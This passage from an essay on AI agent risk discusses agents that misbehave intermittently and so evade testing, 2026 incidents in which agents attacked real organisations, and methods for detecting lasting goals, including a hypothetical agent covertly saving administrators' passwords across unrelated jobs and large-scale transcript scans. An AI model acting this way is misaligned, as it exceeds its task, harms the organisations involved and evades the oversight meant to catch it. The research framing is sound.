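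An agent that misbehaves only sometimes is also harder to catch in testing than one that misbehaves every time, and probably harder to correct. If an agent misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, a tester who runs the test five times has about a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The sceptics are right that unsteady agents are unlikely to carry out a patient, hidden takeover, and existing evidence does not show agents attempting one. Their view that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents fits the incidents of 2026 less well. The agents involved made strange mistakes, but they also pursued a recognisable aim for long enough to attack real organisations.

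### What evidence of lasting goals would look like

Nearly all these measurements concern goals that someone wrote into a prompt. Everitt et al. and Arike et al. both say that they did not study goals a model might have acquired in training. A model could drift easily from an assigned goal because it holds another goal more firmly.

Researchers could test for a lasting goal by looking for the same unassigned aim in unrelated jobs. Suppose an agent saves administrators' passwords while it books travel, translates a manual and repairs a website, though none of these jobs requires them. If it does so under different names and differently worded instructions, even when this hurts its work on the job, a lasting aim becomes a plausible explanation. Researchers should then delete the agent's notes and restart it. If the behaviour stops, the aim was probably in the notes. If it returns, the aim probably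 comes from the model itself, and researchers might find a representation inside the network that influences all three jobs.

Evidence from models' stated preferences is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), cited by Graham and colleagues, asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices were more consistent with a single set of preferences. But Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found that models that preferred one option often failed to prefer an improved version of it. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing.

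Companies could search the records they already have for lasting aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged and found no incident as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about. Searching for lasting aims would be harder, because a saved password in a single transcript looks like carelessness. Companies would have to connect small acts across many jobs and check whether they served the same end.
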